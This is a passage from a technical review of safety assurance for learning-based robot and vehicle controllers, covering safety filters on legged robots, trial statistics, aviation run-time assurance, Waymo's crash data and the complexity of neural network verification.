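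*Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) uses a point model of this kind on two commercial robots. Its safety function $h$ comes from solving Poisson's equation over the free space around the robot. A Go2 quadruped stayed inside the safe set in all three experiments among fixed obstacles. A G1 humanoid avoided a moving obstacle but briefly left the safe set, where $h$ is negative. Tracking error can cause a shallow violation like this, although the obstacle's movement may also have contributed.

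Adding detail to the simple model can narrow the gap. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the filter to a kinematic model of TOCABI, a 100-kilogram humanoid with 33 joints. The model describes how the joints move the body but not the forces involved. The experiments test whether collision avoidance still works under the full dynamics, first in simulation with a deliberately inaccurate model and then on the real robot during tai chi movements and remote control. Such tests can reveal excessive tracking error but cannot prove an upper limit on it.

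The limit also applies to only one tracking controller. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024) tests a filter on a Go1 quadruped with combinations of three planners and three walking controllers, some learned and some based on optimisation. The filter needs no information about how a planner works, but a proof covering all three walking controllers would need an $\varepsilon$ large enough for the least accurate one.

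A cautious margin can also leave the agent with little control. Kochdumper and colleagues simulated a quadrotor that had to fly through 100 tunnels full of boxes, with a low-level controller tracking a simplified trajectory. Their filter changed the agent's command in 5,078 of 5,760 steps, or 88%.

Even a perfect tracking bound covers only collisions between the point and obstacles, not a fall or a leg that swings into a box. *Shield-Loco* (2026) therefore simulates the whole body of a Go2 for the next five footsteps and replans three times per second. It compares this method with two filters that model the robot as a unicycle, and counts violations in the plan separately from physical contacts. If the plan has no violations but the robot still touches something, the error lies in the simulation or the tracking. The method uses a more complete model but gives up the proof, because simulating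 a limited number of plans is not a sound check.

### Safety functions for the whole body

A point model does not help when a robot has to jump, because a robot in mid-air cannot stop or change direction. Oh and colleagues had a Go2 cross a 25-centimetre gap, land and remain safe on the other side. Their value function for staying safe after landing is like the one in a latent safety filter, but it also assumes the worst disturbance within set limits at every step. It is negative in states from which such disturbances could make the robot fall or leave the far side, whatever the robot does. A second value function describes whether the robot can reach a state from which it can stay safe.

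The researchers prove that a filter with the exact values works from almost every state where success is possible, whatever the disturbance does. But nobody can compute the exact values for a system with 36 variables. The researchers approximated them with reinforcement learning in a simulator, so the theorem does not cover the filter on the robot.

The experiment still supports the theory's main idea. In simulation, a filter that only avoided falls left the robot's hind legs on the starting side. A second filter, which also aimed for the far side, made the robot jump, but the landing failed. The full filter made the robot crouch, jump and land safely, both in simulation and on hardware.

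*MAGICS* (2024) uses a similar game to keep a Go2 on its feet. One network learns to keep the robot upright while another learns to push it over. The robot relies on its motion sensors, joint encoders and foot contacts, without a camera. In a hardware test, it withstood a person's tugging for 25 seconds, with a peak force above 120 newtons, roughly the weight of 12 kilograms. According to *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which uses the same method for a game between a robot and an opponent, training converges to a local minimax solution. Neither network can then gain from a small change to its behaviour, but a very different kind of push could still topple the robot.

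*Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed trial results among the learned filters for legged robots. Its Go1 robot runs at up to 3.1 metres per second using an onboard depth camera. One network estimates the distance to obstacles in 11 directions from the camera image. Another uses those distances, the body's motion and the goal's position, but no information about the joints, to predict whether the fast running policy will reach its goal without a collision. If the prediction is too close to failure, the program searches for a velocity that looks safe, and a recovery policy tries to follow it.

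The prediction is about the running policy, so even a perfect prediction would not prove that the recovery policy can save the robot from the state in which that policy takes over.

The researchers trained three versions of each system and tested each in 10,000 simulated episodes, with obstacles packed more tightly than in most of the training.

| System | Collisions | Timeouts | Successes | Average speed when successful |
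|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running policy alone | 21.7% | 1.0% | 77.3% | 2.39 m/s |
| With learned filter | 5.7% | 15.2% | 79.1% | 2.08 m/s |
| Lagrangian training | 9.1% | 13.5% | 77.4% | 1.41 m/s |

The filter prevented about three quarters of the collisions, but most of the episodes it saved timed out before reaching the goal. The theory requires the measure of failure to change gradually, but a collision happens at a single instant, so for training He and colleagues relabelled the ten time steps before each collision with rising values. This mattered a great deal, as the collision rate with the filter was 14.7% without the relabelling.

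On the real robot, the system succeeded in at least 9 of 10 runs at each of three test sites. In a dim corridor, it collided once because the vision network missed an object. He et al. warn that the filter learned only from fixed obstacles, so an object that moves faster than the recovery policy can still hit the robot.

*FAITH* (2026) extends learned filters to a G1 humanoid with 29 joints, which has to regain its balance after a push without touching nearby boxes. When the filter can't prevent harm, it tries to minimise the predicted harm. The laser scanner updates ten times per second, so the robot may act on a scan a tenth of a second old. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 15 centimetres in that time. *FAITH* states that the controller has no formal guarantee and that its hardware demonstrations are qualitative, without failure statistics.

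### What a few trials can establish

The $3/n$ rule from the earlier sections also applies to these hardware trials. With few runs, the exact 95% confidence limit, $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, is noticeably lower than $3/n$. If one of the $n$ runs fails, the approximate limit rises to $4.7/n$. For a continuous test of $T$ seconds without a failure, the limit is about $3/T$ failures per second.

| Experiment | Result | Highest compatible failure rate |
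|---|---|---|
| Quadruped with a point model | Stayed in the safe set in 3 of 3 runs | 63% |
| *Agile But Safe*, a site with no failures | 0 of 10 runs | 26% |
| *Agile But Safe*, dim corridor | 1 collision in 10 runs | 39% |
| *MAGICS*, person tugging | No fall in 25 seconds | One fall every 8 seconds |
| Car in simulated traffic | 0 of 2,000 scenarios | 0.15% |

These limits are the highest rates the trials don't rule out, and the true rates may be far lower. But small samples make it hard to distinguish a good filter from no filter. A robot that collided in 21.7% of runs, as the unfiltered policy did in simulation, would have about a one-in-three chance of completing ten runs with at most one collision.

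The formula also holds only if the runs represent the conditions of use. Ten runs through one corridor are weak evidence of safety in another. At one minute per run, the 3,000 failure-free runs needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would take 50 hours.

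## What assurance do deployed learning-based controllers rely on?

A fleet of driverless taxis, unlike a laboratory robot, drives for thousands of hours every day, so its operator can count real failures. Deployed systems also usually combine the learned controller with simpler safeguards, such as fixed limits, a backup controller or a person who can take over. None of the operators discussed here has published a proof about the learned controller.

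### A simple controller in reserve

Run-time assurance in aviation builds on the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A switch transfers control from the sophisticated controller to a simple one while the simple one can still recover the system. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose backup control laws came from the older 747.

ASTM F3269, an industry standard from 2017, applies the idea to aircraft with functions too complex to certify in the usual way. It separates the complex function from the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions. Engineers then concentrate their evidence on the simpler parts and the sensor data those parts use.

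The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system works on the same principle, except that the untrusted controller is a human pilot, who may be distracted or unconscious. The US Air Force began fielding it in 2014. The system keeps predicting the path of one recovery manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up at about 5 g, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. It takes over only when the aircraft is about to lose its last chance to recover.

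Suppose an aircraft dives at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second. It loses about 137 metres of height in a 5 g pull-up, plus another 100 for each second of delay before the pull-up. If damage or extra weight limits the aircraft to 4 g, the pull-up takes 182 metres, and a monitor still set for 5 g will act too late. An error in the terrain map can have the same effect.

### ACAS X and its tables

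ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to succeed the current warning system on airliners. Its logic is close to reinforcement learning, but it does not learn by trial and error. Engineers modeled two approaching aircraft as a Markov decision process, and a computer solved it backwards in time to produce a table of the expected cost of each possible advisory, such as "climb" or "descend", in each state. For vertical advisories, the state consists of the height difference, the two vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft pass each other and the current advisory.

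Developers tested the tables on large numbers of simulated encounters. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues derived the region in which each advisory is provably safe if the pilot follows it within a limited delay and with a minimum acceleration. They compared these regions with the actual tables.

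As a simplified example, suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height and one pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If the pilot responds after 5 seconds and accelerates at a quarter of a g, the aircraft will have gained 100 feet about 10.6 seconds after the advisory. An advisory issued 11 seconds before the aircraft pass is therefore safe, but one issued 10 seconds before is too late.

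The comparison found states where an early version of the table gave an advisory that the theorem did not support, which the developers could then examine. This is the closest any system in this section comes to a formal proof about its decision logic. However, the proof covers a mathematical model of the encounter, and the logic is a table, not a neural network. The networks in the well-known ACAS Xu proofs were built for research to approximate such tables.

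### Learned agents in a fighter jet

In December 2022, developers installed learned air-combat agents in the X-62A, a modified F-16, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The aircraft already had a system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits to keep it within a safe operating range. The Air Current reports that this system dates from the late 1990s and stayed unchanged when engineers upgraded the computers to run machine learning.

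Safety pilots on board were a further safeguard. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that they could disengage the agent independently but never had to during the dogfights. According to the same account, the military had previously prohibited machine learning in such roles because of the high risk and the lack of independent control.

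The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. They began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, which gives a safety pilot little time to notice and correct an error.

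The fixed safety system made this pace of change possible. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory says the team can update an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems. The team would have to repeat any proof about the agent's network after each update.

The flights are weak evidence about the agents. Even if no pilot had intervened in any of the 21 flights, the rate of needed interventions could still be as high as 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. The software also changed between flights, so they did not repeatedly test the same controller. A lack of pilot interventions also would not show how often the automatic limits were needed. A safety pilot is always aboard, as FlightGlobal notes, so the programme has not tested whether the automatic limits are enough on their own.

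### What aviation regulators ask for

Under conventional aviation software rules, engineers trace each piece of code to a requirement. They cannot do this for the individual weights of a neural network, so regulators are developing separate guidance.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It covers AI that assists humans (Level 1) and AI that cooperates with them (Level 2), according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation. The techniques covered by the first proposal include supervised and unsupervised learning. Reinforcement learning is usually considered a third category, so a developer could not assume that the proposal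 applies to a controller trained with it.

EASA asks for evidence that a system performs its function safely within a declared operational domain. According to a paper on EASA's approach for an international meeting of aviation authorities, this includes defined requirements, verification, robustness tests, performance monitoring and control over changes to the system and its training data. A mathematical proof could contribute to verification. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied this in a 2023 report, using a network that estimates how long a mechanical part will last. But much of the evidence concerns the development process and later monitoring, which a proof about a network would not replace.

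The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes systems that stop learning before deployment from those that continue to learn in operation. This distinction matters because a proof about a network applies to the version that was verified, and further learning changes the network. The roadmap proposes starting with lower-risk uses and developing assurance methods from there.

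### Checking a driverless car's planned path

Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, trains its driving model partly with reinforcement learning in simulation. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one network that combines camera, lidar and radar data, another that interprets unusual scenes, and a third component that predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car. A separate onboard layer then verifies each path.

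This resembles a safety filter, but Waymo does not disclose what the layer checks, how often it rejects a path or what the car does after a rejection. The learned model also produces some of the signals used in the check, so the check is not fully independent of the model. Waymo describes its safety as "proven, not just promised", but the post contains no mathematical proof.

Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, has published an example of an explicit rule. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua require a car at speed $v$ to keep at least this distance from a car ahead at speed $w$:

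$$d = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{w^2}{2B}$$

The rear car may accelerate at up to $a$ during its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at $b$ or harder. The front car brakes at no more than $B$. If both travel at 15 metres per second, with $\rho = 0.5$ seconds, $a = 2$, $b = 4$ and $B = 8$, the rear car must stay about 26 metres behind. A program can check this distance for any planned path, whatever network proposed it, but only for cars that the sensors detect.

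Tesla, Wayve and Waabi rely more heavily on the network and are developing "end-to-end" systems that turn sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, which favours the company with the longest testing record, and has not published the comparison behind it.

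### The safety case

Before a release, Waymo argues in a safety case that its system is safe. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues) defines a safety case as a formal way to explain how a company determines that its system is safe enough for public roads. "Formal" here means structured and documented. The safety case includes a description of the system, the development methods, the measures used to judge the system and the test results. The goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk", which Waymo (2025) assesses with twelve criteria. This standard accepts some remaining risk, so even when fully met it is weaker than a hard guarantee.

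The testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's safety-case programme over several months. Waymo (2025) reports that the auditors reviewed policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that the programme followed the relevant industry guidance and an international standard. The audit is evidence that Waymo applies its process consistently, but it does not independently establish how the driving model will behave.

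A hard guarantee would be difficult to reconcile with normal traffic. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a January 2026 collision in Santa Monica, in which a Waymo car braked but hit a student who had crossed quickly between two queued vehicles. The car was travelling at 17 miles per hour, and she reported minor injuries. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared, with no delay, can stop within two metres only from speeds below 12 miles per hour. If a pedestrian could appear two metres ahead at any moment, a provably safe car would have to pass every queue below that speed.

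### How much 271 million miles can show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to the company's safety data. The $3/n$ rule works for miles as well as robot trials, and the table applies it to three human benchmarks. The first two come from Waymo and cover roads like those its cars use. The third is the nationwide figure that Kalra and Paddock (2016) used in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study.

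| Event | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers. With three events, the upper limit rises from $3/n$ to $7.75/n$, or 0.029 per million miles. That is about a seventh of the human rate, so chance alone cannot explain the difference. The count could rise, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category if it cannot obtain the police report in time.

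There isn't yet enough data to draw a conclusion about deaths, and Waymo itself considers its mileage too low for a significant result. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that two people died in crashes involving Waymo cars in San Francisco and Arizona, although neither car appeared to be at fault. Such statistics count involvement regardless of fault. With two deaths, Waymo would need about 580 million miles to show a rate below the nationwide benchmark. That figure is only a rough guide because the benchmark includes freeways and other areas.

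Independent researchers found a similar but smaller advantage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The IIHS, a research institute funded by car insurers, read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

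These results apply only where the cars drove. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that the IIHS study included no freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Driverless cars also often travel empty, so their crashes can injure fewer people. Waymo replies that its cars have similarly few crashes in which an airbag deploys, a measure that does not depend on whether anyone is inside.

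Waymo's mileage statistics also combine all its software releases, although an update can change how the car drives. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) estimates that the fleet drove more than 100 million miles in seven months, or about 3.3 million a week. At that pace, a new release would need about four weeks without a serious injury to pass the second test in the table, and about a year and a half without a death to pass the third. Waymo therefore has to rely on simulation and its safety case to decide whether to deploy an update.

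### Failures that crash rates miss

Stopping is a dependable fallback for a robot arm, but on a freeway it can cause a crash. Understanding AI examined 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or deployed an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's own mistakes almost always came from excessive caution. In one case, a Waymo not qualified for freeways took a wrong turn onto one and stopped in the right lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

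Waymo can also respond to a weakness by limiting where its cars drive. In May 2026, it paused freeway service in several cities to improve how the cars handle construction sites, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). Limiting where the cars drive restores a premise of Waymo's safety argument without changing the network, but it reduces what the service can do.

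Other failures don't appear in crash rates. Land Line reports that a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and queried a remote assistant about whether the signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. The learned driver had stopped correctly, but the wrong answer from the human safeguard led it to proceed.

The school district documented 19 violations. Waymo updated its software, but most of the incidents regulators are now reviewing happened after it said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. An explicit rule against passing a stopped school bus would be easy to write for a path checker, but to apply it the car has to recognise the school bus and detect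 that its signals are on.

### Companies that publish no driverless mileage

The IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. It also found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, which has since closed its taxi service, and 10 involving Amazon's Zoox. US rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders can't tell whether those numbers are high or low.

A Tesla executive told the US Senate in 2026 that cars using the company's supervised system travel 5.1 million miles per major collision, compared with a US average of 699,000, according to Republic World's *Waymo To Defend Self-Driving Safety Record, Warn on China* (2026). A human driver supervises the system and can correct it, so this figure measures their combined safety. It can't establish how safe the network would be alone, although Tesla began offering rides in Austin without safety monitors in January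 2026.

### Cooling plants, chemical plants and fusion plasmas

Industrial plants are easier to protect than cars because engineers can often specify the safe range of every valve and temperature. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), Google DeepMind described a system that directly controlled cooling in Google's data centres. Every five minutes, the system used neural networks to predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, then chose the best one within the safety constraints. It discarded settings whose effects it could not predict confidently. The data centre's own control system then checked the instructions against limits set by its operators.

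If something went wrong, control passed to conventional rules, and operators could switch the AI off at any time. Google reported energy savings of around 30%. It did not publish failure rates or the full set of limits, so the savings are much better documented than the safety. Human supervision is more credible here than in a dogfight because buildings usually take minutes to warm up.

In 2022, the Japanese company Yokogawa reported that a reinforcement learning controller had run part of a chemical plant for 35 days. Even if no safety failures occurred in that time, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that they happen less than about once every 12 days on average. As in the data centre, the stronger protection comes from the plant's existing control and shutdown systems.

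Fusion plasmas change much faster. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas Through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network in simulation to control 19 magnetic coils in TCV, a research reactor in Switzerland. The network issued commands 10,000 times per second. A conventional controller started each plasma and handed over to the network at a fixed time. During training, the researchers discouraged the network from entering conditions that their simulator modelled poorly. This training incentive reduces reliance on bad predictions but has no proven bound. An unstable plasma in a small research device also does far less damage than it could in a power plant.

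### The systems compared

| System | Learned component | Trusted component | Evidence offered | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 ground avoidance | None, a human flies | Recovery manoeuvre and terrain map | Flight tests and service | None needed for a learned part |
| ACAS X | None, a table from optimisation | The table, checked before use | Simulated encounters | Safe regions in a model, compared with an early table |
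| X-62A | Air-combat agents | Over 200 limits, safety pilots | 21 flights | None published |
| Waymo | Driving model | Path checks, limited operating area | Safety case, audit, 271.3 million miles | None published |
| Tesla, supervised | Driving network | Human driver | Company collision figures | None published |
| Google cooling | Prediction networks | Local limits, fallback rules, operators | Energy savings | None published |
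| Yokogawa plant | Process controller | Existing plant controls | 35-day run | None published |
| TCV plasma | Coil controller | Conventional controller until handover | Experiments | None published |

### What a proof about the monitor buys

A proof about the monitor stays valid when engineers replace the learned controller, and it can reduce the testing needed. Suppose a controller issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one such command in 10,000. If these failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through once in 10 million hours. Engineers would struggle to measure such a low rate directly, but they could test the two parts separately.

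The calculation depends heavily on the controller and the monitor failing independently. If 1% of the dangerous commands arise because the sensors missed an object, and the monitor uses the same sensor data, it will miss those commands too. One dangerous command then gets through every 100,000 hours, a hundred times as often as if the failures were independent. A proof of the monitor's logic would not reveal this problem, because the logic works correctly on the data it receives. Waymo's path checks use signals from the driving model, so they could share its errors, and outsiders cannot judge the checks without knowing which signals those are.

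Even with independent sensors, the F-16's ground-avoidance system would not prevent collisions with other aircraft, because its limits concern only the ground. A self-driving taxi would need limits for stopped school buses, hidden pedestrians and freeway lanes where stopping is dangerous. For each of these, it would need a reliable way to recognise the situation and a fallback that is safe in it.

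## Is the restriction to small systems fundamental or temporary?

The largest learned controllers with a proof have six to twelve state variables, while a simulated humanoid can have about a hundred. Complexity theory gives several reasons to expect this gap to last. But better algorithms have already closed it for systems with special structure, including a network of 13,659 oscillators.

### How hard it is to check one network

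Verifying a network means showing that no input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the opposite problem, deciding whether a bad input exists, is NP-complete even for networks with one layer. A bad input is easy to confirm once found, but most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can find one quickly in every case. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) extends the hardness proof to networks that use only ReLU units.

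These proofs translate a logic puzzle into a network with one neuron for each unknown in the puzzle, so the networks they prove hard are wide. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the problem is still NP-complete for narrow, deep networks with four neurons per layer and a single input between 0 and 1. A small number of variables therefore does not make a network easy to verify.

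More input variables make verification harder. A layer of 64 ReLU units divides a two-dimensional input space into at most 2,081 pieces, and its output is a linear function on each piece. A program can check them all. The maximum rises to about 83 million pieces in six dimensions and about 4 trillion in twelve. For a fixed number of dimensions, this maximum grows polynomially with the number of units, with the dimension as the exponent. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a standard assumption, no verification algorithm can keep the exponent in its running time constant as the dimension grows.

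They prove the same for deciding exactly whether one zonotope lies inside another, which some safety filters must do at every step. In practice, filters use a faster test that may reject a set that fits but never accepts one that doesn't.

All these theorems concern the worst case. They show that some networks would defeat any fast verifier, but not that trained controllers are among them. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that this hardness does not always depend on finely matched weights and can survive a little random noise. The proof encodes each condition of a logic puzzle as four ReLU units, so that the network's highest output shows how many conditions can hold at once. Random noise of about 0.0005 on every weight almost never changes the answer. Unless all NP problems have fast randomised algorithms, no exact verifier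 can be fast on average for every network with such noise.

Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify. In the verification competition, CORA verified one navigation robot controller about 180 times faster than another of the same size, which suggests that difficulty depends heavily on training.

### Safety without a time limit

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study the simplest kind of closed loop, in which a ReLU network with four neurons per layer repeatedly updates four numbers between 0 and 1:

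$$x_{k+1} = N(x_k)$$

Deciding whether the system can reach a given region within $T$ steps is NP-complete if the size of the problem is measured in proportion to $T$. If it is measured by the number of digits in $T$, the problem is NEXP-complete, and no polynomial-time algorithm can exist. Without a time limit, the problem is undecidable, so no program can answer correctly in every case.

The proof builds a network that imitates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The network stores the machine's memory in the digits of its four numbers and reads the next digit by multiplying by 4. Deciding whether the system reaches the region would therefore require deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which is impossible in general.

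This construction needs perfect precision. Each multiplication also makes any error four times larger, so an error in the sixteenth decimal place makes the first decimal place wrong after about 26 steps. With a sensor accurate to one part in a thousand, this happens after five steps.

*Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (2023) turns this observation into a general result. Reachability becomes decidable if arbitrarily small disturbances don't change which states the system can reach. A program can then search in parallel for a path to the unsafe state and for a proof that no path exists even with a tiny disturbance, and one of the searches must eventually succeed. If the harmless disturbance is not too small, deciding reachability takes only polynomial memory, although it may still take exponential time. *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*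 (2026) defines "not too small" as a disturbance whose size can be written with polynomially many digits.

Legged robots are hybrid systems, which combine continuous movement with sudden changes, such as a foot hitting the ground. Verifying such systems is also undecidable in general, but *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) gives a method that can prove every true, robust reachability property, even over unlimited time. However, *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) describes work by Henzinger and Raskin in which hybrid systems remain undecidable under a different definition of robustness, based on neighbouring trajectories.

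Undecidability is therefore a weak argument that guarantees must stay limited to small systems. A machine whose safety depends on the sixteenth decimal place is not safe in practice, so engineers lose little by excluding such machines. The possibly exponential running time is a more serious obstacle.

### Safety when part of the state is hidden

*Equivalence of Games with Probabilistic Uncertainty and Partial-observation Games* (2012) collects results for agents that receive observations instead of the full state, including that finding a policy that stays safe with certainty is EXPTIME-complete. Carr and colleagues noted this result for their shields, and *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) builds on it. Unlike NP-completeness, EXPTIME-completeness rules out an algorithm that is fast for every model even if P equals NP. For some other goals, the problem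 is undecidable. For example, no algorithm can always determine whether a robot has any chance of returning to its charging station infinitely often.

These results are about finding a policy for a model with finitely many states. Checking an existing policy can be much easier. If the policy has finite memory, a program can go through every combination of policy memory and model state in polynomial time. But a camera-based robot has a very large number of states, and its memory is usually large too.

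Hamilton–Jacobi grid methods are limited to about six variables because they visit every grid point, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables. This is a different kind of obstacle, since other methods don't have to visit every point.

### What better tools can gain

For most common shapes, such as boxes and zonotopes, the computation that set-based methods need per step grows polynomially with the number of variables. Moving a zonotope with $p$ directions through one linear step in $n$ dimensions takes $n^2p$ multiplications. With five directions per variable, that is 8,640 multiplications for 12 variables and 5.3 million for 102, which a laptop can do in milliseconds.

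Real robots have nonlinear dynamics, so the program has to approximate their equations and enlarge the set to cover the error. This error grows with the size of the set, so set-based methods scale well only while the sets stay small. The program has to split larger sets, which can make the amount of computation grow exponentially again.

Engineers can also divide a system into parts. If a ten-variable model splits into three independent groups of four, four and two variables, a grid with 100 points per variable shrinks from $10^{20}$ points to about 200 million. The result is exact only if the groups don't affect each other and the safety rule applies to each one separately. Otherwise, the proof has to treat the other groups as a disturbance, which makes the result more conservative. Ignoring the connection can miss a danger. For example, Pac-Man may be able to escape either of two ghosts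 alone, but not both when he is in a corridor between them.

Faster hardware helps too, because a GPU can calculate bounds for many regions at once. Vertovec and colleagues name network size and state dimension as the two bottlenecks of verification. In their tests, the number of regions grew by a factor of about 30 to 45 per added variable between two variables and four. At that rate, a computer a thousand times faster could handle about two more variables. Getting from the four-variable cart-pole to a humanoid with 102 variables would take nearly 50 such speedups. This estimate rests on very few systems, but it suggests that faster hardware alone will not make it possible to verify systems as large as the humanoid.

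### A certificate for 13,659 oscillators

Alavi and colleagues avoid the exponential growth by using a property called monotonicity. A system is monotone if raising any of its state variables or inputs never lowers any variable at the next step:

$$x \le y \;\text{ and }\; u \le v \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(x,u) \le f(y,v)$$

In road traffic, for example, adding cars to one stretch of road now can't lead to fewer cars on any stretch a moment later. The method also requires that an unsafe state stay unsafe when any variable rises, just as a congested road stays congested when more cars join it. For such systems, safety provably holds exactly when a monotone certificate $B$ exists. Unlike the function $h$ for the cart, $B$ is low in safe states and high in unsafe ones.

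Suppose a road has two segments, and a box contains all states with a density of 20 to 30 in the first and 10 to 20 in the second. Every state in the box is at or below the upper corner, $(30, 20)$, so the state that follows it is at or below the one that follows the corner. A single simulator query at the corner therefore covers the whole box. The lower corner, $(20, 10)$, shows whether the certificate accepts anything in the box at all. In the simplest version, the check for each box is

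$$B(\text{lower corner}) \le \delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad B(f(\text{upper corner})) \le \delta$$

The program covers the state space with finitely many boxes and trains a network to pass the check at their corners, along with similar checks for the initial and unsafe states. Because the network is monotone by design, zero loss at these points is a proof, which zero loss at randomly sampled states normally is not. The proof assumes that the system is also monotone, which the queries do not establish.

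The simple check is often too strict for large boxes, so the method can check $K$ steps ahead instead of one. On a two-segment road, four boxes were enough with $K = 100$, whereas the program needed 103,000 with $K = 1$.

| System | State variables | Steps $K$ | Samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 2,000 | 100 | 2,301 | 62 s |
| Freeway traffic | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 542 s |
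| Ribosome model | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16,001 | 3.9 h |
| Fully connected oscillators | 9,000 | 2 | 9,007 | 396 s |
| Oscillators on a power-grid layout | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 787 s |

The two competing methods produced no certificate for any of these systems. Both had already failed on the population model with three variables.

Alavi and colleagues prove that the number of simulator queries grows at most linearly with the number of variables $n$, provided that the number of boxes doesn't depend on $n$. Their benchmarks do not appear to meet this condition, because the road is unsafe if any segment is too full, and describing this takes one box per segment. The sample counts still grow only linearly. Every count in the table equals $n + 3K + 1$, which would fit one sample per variable plus three simulated runs of $K$ steps.

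The certificates are valid, but the benchmarks are easier than their size suggests. In the freeway model, suppose every segment has a density of 30 and cars enter at the maximum rate of 7.5. The first segment passes on about 11.8, the middle segments pass on exactly what they receive, and the last segment receives 11.8 and releases 13.2, so no density rises. Because the system is monotone, densities that start at or below 30 can never exceed 30, which is below the limit of 40. The same calculation proves safety whether the model has 1,000 segments or a million.

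The oscillators are just as simple. In the paper's equations, each oscillator's phase changes only through its own control input and the pull of its neighbours. Neighbours can only pull the highest phase down, so the system stays safe even if the controller does nothing.

The method finds a certificate from queries, without access to the equations, so it is more general than these calculations. But the experiments do not show that it could certify a system of this size whose safety is hard to prove.

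### What the embedding costs

Alavi and colleagues write that focusing on monotone systems loses little generality, because any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. The usual embedding doubles the number of variables by replacing each one with an upper and a lower bound. They don't test this embedding, since all their benchmark systems are already monotone.

A weight on a spring shows how much precision this can lose. With suitable units, its position and speed move around a circle. Suppose each step turns the state by 0.1 radians, so that a full swing takes about 63 steps. The true set of possible states only rotates and never grows. The embedding, however, encloses it in a new upright box at every step, and the box becomes wider by a factor of

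$$\cos 0.1 + \sin 0.1 \approx 1.095$$

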